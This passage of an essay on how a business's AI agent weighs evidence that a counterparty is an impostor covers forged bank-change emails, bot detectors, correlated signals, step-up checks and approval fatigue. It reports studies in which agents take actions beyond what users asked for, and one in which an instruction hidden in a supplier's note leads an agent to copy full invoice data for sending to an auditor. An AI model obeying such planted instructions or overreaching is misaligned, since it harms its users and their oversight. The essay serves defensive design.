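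The middle range is wide, which helps because nobody at a six-person firm knows the true rate of forgery. If the domain check works as assumed, ringing about the bank account is the cheapest choice whether one such email in 1,300 is fake or one in 13. The firm could not find the rate by counting fakes either, because at 0.43% it would have to receive more than 2,300 emails that passed the check before it could expect to see ten.

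A thief may make several small requests. At 0.43%, ringing becomes cheaper than acting once *L*ₐ exceeds about £740. Four £200 requests from the same address total £800, which exceeds that threshold, although no single request does. The runtime should therefore add up the amounts a counterparty has requested since somebody last confirmed its identity.

Online services already handle logins this way. Freeman, Jain and colleagues (2016), in *Who Are You?*, scored LinkedIn logins that used the correct password by multiplying prior odds by likelihood ratios. Their system accepts logins with low scores, refuses those with high scores and asks for more evidence in between, such as a code sent to the user's phone. When the score used only the internet address and the browser, the riskiest 10% of logins contained 89% of the known account takeovers. Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022), in *Pump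 Up Password Security!*, tested the same method on 31.3 million login attempts by 3.3 million users of a telecoms company's service. It could block more than 99% of attackers who had the password and imitated some of the victim's usual circumstances, while seldom asking genuine users for more evidence.

The method depends on the user's login history, and Wiefling and colleagues had only about four data points per feature for the average user. With a simpler method that only looked for exact matches in the user's past logins, a tiny change in the threshold cut protection against attackers using a virtual private network from 96% to 53%.

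### When few of the callers are bots

The threshold is very different for free measuring visits. An agent that accepts a false booking wastes £40. If one visit in three leads to a staircase that earns the firm £900, turning away a genuine customer costs £300 on average. The agent should refuse a booking only when it is more than about 88% (300/340) sure that the booking is false.

Suppose the firm runs a bot detector that correctly identifies 77% of people and 77% of bots, roughly GPTZero's accuracy on single conversations. Of 2,000 visitors, 5% are bots, and for simplicity, every bot makes false bookings.

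| | Bots | People |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 100 | 1,900 |
| Detector raises an alarm | 77 | 437 |

Only 77 of the 514 alarms (15%) are for bots. The detector flags more ordinary customers than bots because there are nineteen times as many of them. An agent that refused everyone the detector flagged would turn away 437 people to stop 77 bots.

The detector is still worth running. Without it, each visitor has a 5% chance of being a bot, and at that level it is cheapest to book the visit without checking. Ringing first saves money once the chance is above about 8%. An alarm raises the chance to 15%, so it is worth ringing the visitors the detector flags. Ringing all 514 of them costs about £1,540 and saves about £2,900 in wasted visits.

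A detector's own score can mislead in the same way. If its makers tuned it on equal numbers of bots and people, a score of 77% is correct for that mixture but far too high for the firm's website. Elkan gives a formula for converting a probability from one base rate to another. The runtime multiplies the detector's odds by the firm's prior odds and divides by the prior odds in the tuning data. Here that gives odds of 77/23 × 5/95 ÷ 1 ≈ 0.18, or the same 15% probability. The formula assumes that bots and people each look the same in both places and only their proportions differ, which stops being true when a new generation of bots appears.

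### Signals that fail together

It is tempting to multiply every likelihood ratio the agent can find. The supplier's email passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and its address is in the contact book. If each of these were a separate signal with a ratio of 20/95, the odds would be

2/98 × (20/95)⁴ ≈ 0.00004,

or one fake in 25,000. On that figure, acting would cost 80p on average, and the agent would change the account without ringing anybody.

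But a thief inside the supplier's mailbox passes all four checks. The 20% of fakes that pass the first check are nearly the same 20% that pass the others, so the three later checks add almost nothing and the true probability of a fake is still close to 0.43%. An agent that treated the checks as independent would be about a hundred times too confident. A quoted email thread, correct job numbers and a familiar sign-off don't help either, since the thief can read the clerk's sent mail.

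An agent can multiply the likelihood ratios of two signals when being deceived by one wouldn't make it more likely to be deceived by the other. To test this, it can ask what a thief would have to steal to fake both. If one password would be enough, the agent should count only the stronger signal. A thief with the supplier's email password would need something else to answer a call to the number on file, unless the supplier's phones and email run through the same account, which is now fairly common.

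Suspicious signals can also share a harmless cause. When the owner buys a new phone, she may appear with an unknown device, a new browser and an unfamiliar internet address all at once. An agent that multiplied the three likelihood ratios as if the signals were independent would be nearly certain that she was an impostor, even though the new phone explains all three.

Freeman and colleagues assume the signals are independent because they have too few logins per user to do otherwise, and they admit that the assumption is false. Phone browsers, for instance, turn up more often on phone companies' networks. With only two signals, the correlation was too weak to spoil the result. Elkan notes that methods built on this assumption usually give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, though they tend to rank cases in the right order. A firm can therefore rely on such a score much more to pick the riskiest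 tenth of its mail than to judge whether *p* is above or below 0.1%. Elkan recommends finding the score threshold by trial, and Freeman and colleagues use known takeovers to learn how much weight to give each signal. Both methods need labelled examples, which a joinery firm is unlikely to have.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule for declining to decide also no longer gives the best tradeoff when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for the different classes. This gives the firm a reason to set the agent's thresholds for acting and refusing separately, and to leave a generous gap between them.

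### Signals that impostors wear down

A likelihood ratio depends on who the impostor is, and impostors adapt to what their targets check. Freeman and colleagues usually had no data on how attackers log in, so they assumed that an attacker logs in like a random user of the site. Suppose 1% of all logins come from Norway, but 98% of one woman's do. Under that assumption, she is about a hundred times as likely as an attacker to log in from Norway. If the attacker has looked her up and rented a server in Oslo, the ratio is about one. Freeman and colleagues say their assumption suits indiscriminate attacks, but a forged invoice that names the right supplier is a targeted attack.

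LinkedIn's records show how large the difference can be. The table gives the share of logins from a country the account had used before.

| Logins | From a familiar country |
|---|---|
| Genuine | 96.3% |
| One botnet's attempts | 1.0% |
| Accounts that thieves took over | 93.3% |

A familiar country favours the genuine user over the botnet by 96 to 1, but over the successful thieves by only 1.03 to 1. Selection partly explains the difference, since LinkedIn already checked the country and the sample contains only the takeovers that got past. Either way, anyone adding a further check can't count a signal again on traffic it has already filtered.

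Easy voice cloning has similarly made voice a weaker signal. The runtime should therefore store each ratio with its date and supporting evidence. It should rely most on signals that will probably stay hard to fake for some time, such as possession of a private key, and treat the ratio for an easily faked signal as an upper limit on the strength of that evidence.

Repeated attempts also make a signal less reliable. If each fake has a 20% chance of passing and the attempts are independent, a fraudster who sends five has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one through. The runtime should keep a count of failures for each claimed identity, as it does with security questions.

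### What makes a good step-up check

A step-up check is an extra verification that the agent asks for before an action when it doesn't yet have enough evidence. The call to the supplier is an example. It uses a channel that was set up beforehand and that someone who has broken into the mailbox probably doesn't control.

The caller should also ask about the action, not only the sender. If the caller asks "Did you email us this morning?", a clerk who sent a different email will truthfully say yes. It is better to ask the clerk for the new account number, without reading it to her first, and check that it matches the one in the message.

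The check has to match the suspected impostor. Freeman and colleagues point out that a CAPTCHA shown after the password can stop only a bot, whereas a code sent to the user's phone or email also stops a human thief who can't access the code.

The agent can also limit the harm from a mistake. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, recommends spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the person before anything unusual or irreversible, a receipt, and a way to undo the result. Loosemore argues that these measures protect a service when software arrives with no evidence about itself.

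The joinery agent could pay the one invoice to the new account and leave the old account on file, which would cut *L*ₐ from £20,000 to £4,800. Acting would then cost about £21 on average, so ringing would still be much cheaper. If the agent could schedule the payment for the next day, and the supplier reliably saw a notice sent to its second contact before then, *L*ₐ might fall to a few hundred pounds and the agent could go ahead without a call. Delay does little harm for most invoices, and it is probably the least used of these measures.

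### Asking the principal

The remaining check is to ask the owner. She has information the runtime lacks, for instance that the timber yard's director told her last week about a change of bank. How useful her answer is depends heavily on how the agent words the question.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions to approve or deny actions proposed by an agent. Half of the actions broke a restriction set by the user. In one scenario, the user allows only summary totals to go to the company's auditor. An instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The request looks fine on its own because the recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless.

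Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined result in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

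Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Hossain and colleagues couldn't show that arranging the facts better also helped. They estimated a 7.9-percentage-point reduction between the last two prompts after adjustment, but the interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

An approval can be treated as another signal. With the best prompt, its likelihood ratio is 24.2/85.8, or about 0.28, which is weaker evidence than the pass on the domain check. Starting from 0.43%, an approval lowers the probability of forgery to 0.12%, still a little above the 0.1% threshold. With the short description, it would be 0.26%. The owner may well do better than these volunteers, who weren't judging forged invoices from a supplier they knew. But half the requests they saw were bad, which gave them reason to be alert, while she might see one a year.

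It is her money, so she is free to take the risk, but the agent should make sure she knows she is taking one. "Pay Oakyard £4,800?" leaves out what she needs to judge that risk. A better request would be: "This email asks for a new bank account for Oakyard. If you approve, this £4,800 invoice and all later ones will be paid there. The email came from Oakyard's domain, but nobody has confirmed it by phone. Your instruction was to pay Oakyard at the account on file." The runtime should fill in the account and the amount from the action it is about to carry out, because a model that a fraudster has misled may describe it wrongly.

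### The price of asking too often

An owner will read that question if it comes twice a year, but not if it comes twenty times a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, where people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of whether people catch dangerous actions when asked for approval. The company paid 1,053 testers to work with its coding agent, which asked their permission before running commands. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command instead of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. If refusals decline similarly elsewhere, a person who has answered fifty unnecessary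 questions is about 70% less likely to refuse a dangerous request.

An automatic classifier stopped 89% of the same commands, and its rate didn't fall as sessions went on. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the result as its reason for making the classifier the default. The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been more careless than people are with their own files. Simon Willison accepts on his weblog that confirmation fatigue is real, but notes that the classifier still lets 11% through.

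In ordinary use, people approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are presumably safe, so that rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully people review them. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Plans come up less often and cover more, which suggests that an owner will think carefully about a few substantial questions.

Some people switch the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user couldn't tell from the command in the prompt what would happen to the files. A joinery owner tired of questions about hinges might switch the prompts off, and the agent would then stop asking about bank accounts too.

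Asking fewer questions isn't enough by itself. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared three ways of supervising an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 113 participants had no background in software. One group had to approve each action, a second had a model review the actions, and a third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

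The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 per person. Yet the people who set them blocked fewer of the excessive actions than people who were asked to approve every action, by about 20 percentage points. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. They approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through in this group. Yan compared whole designs, so he can't tell which feature made people more lenient. Perhaps having set the rules made them feel protected.

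The joinery firm should settle the worst case beforehand, with a rule that no email can change a supplier's bank details until somebody has rung the number on file. The runtime can enforce this without relying on the owner's judgement when she is busy or tired. The agent can then keep its questions for cases where she has information the runtime lacks, and make low-stakes decisions, such as moving a delivery, without her.

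The agent shouldn't learn to trust a counterparty from its user's approvals. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping the review when they were short of time, so a run of approvals may reflect fatigue or habit. If a user has approved forty orders from the same hinge shop, the agent has learned that she wants hinges but very little about who runs the shop.
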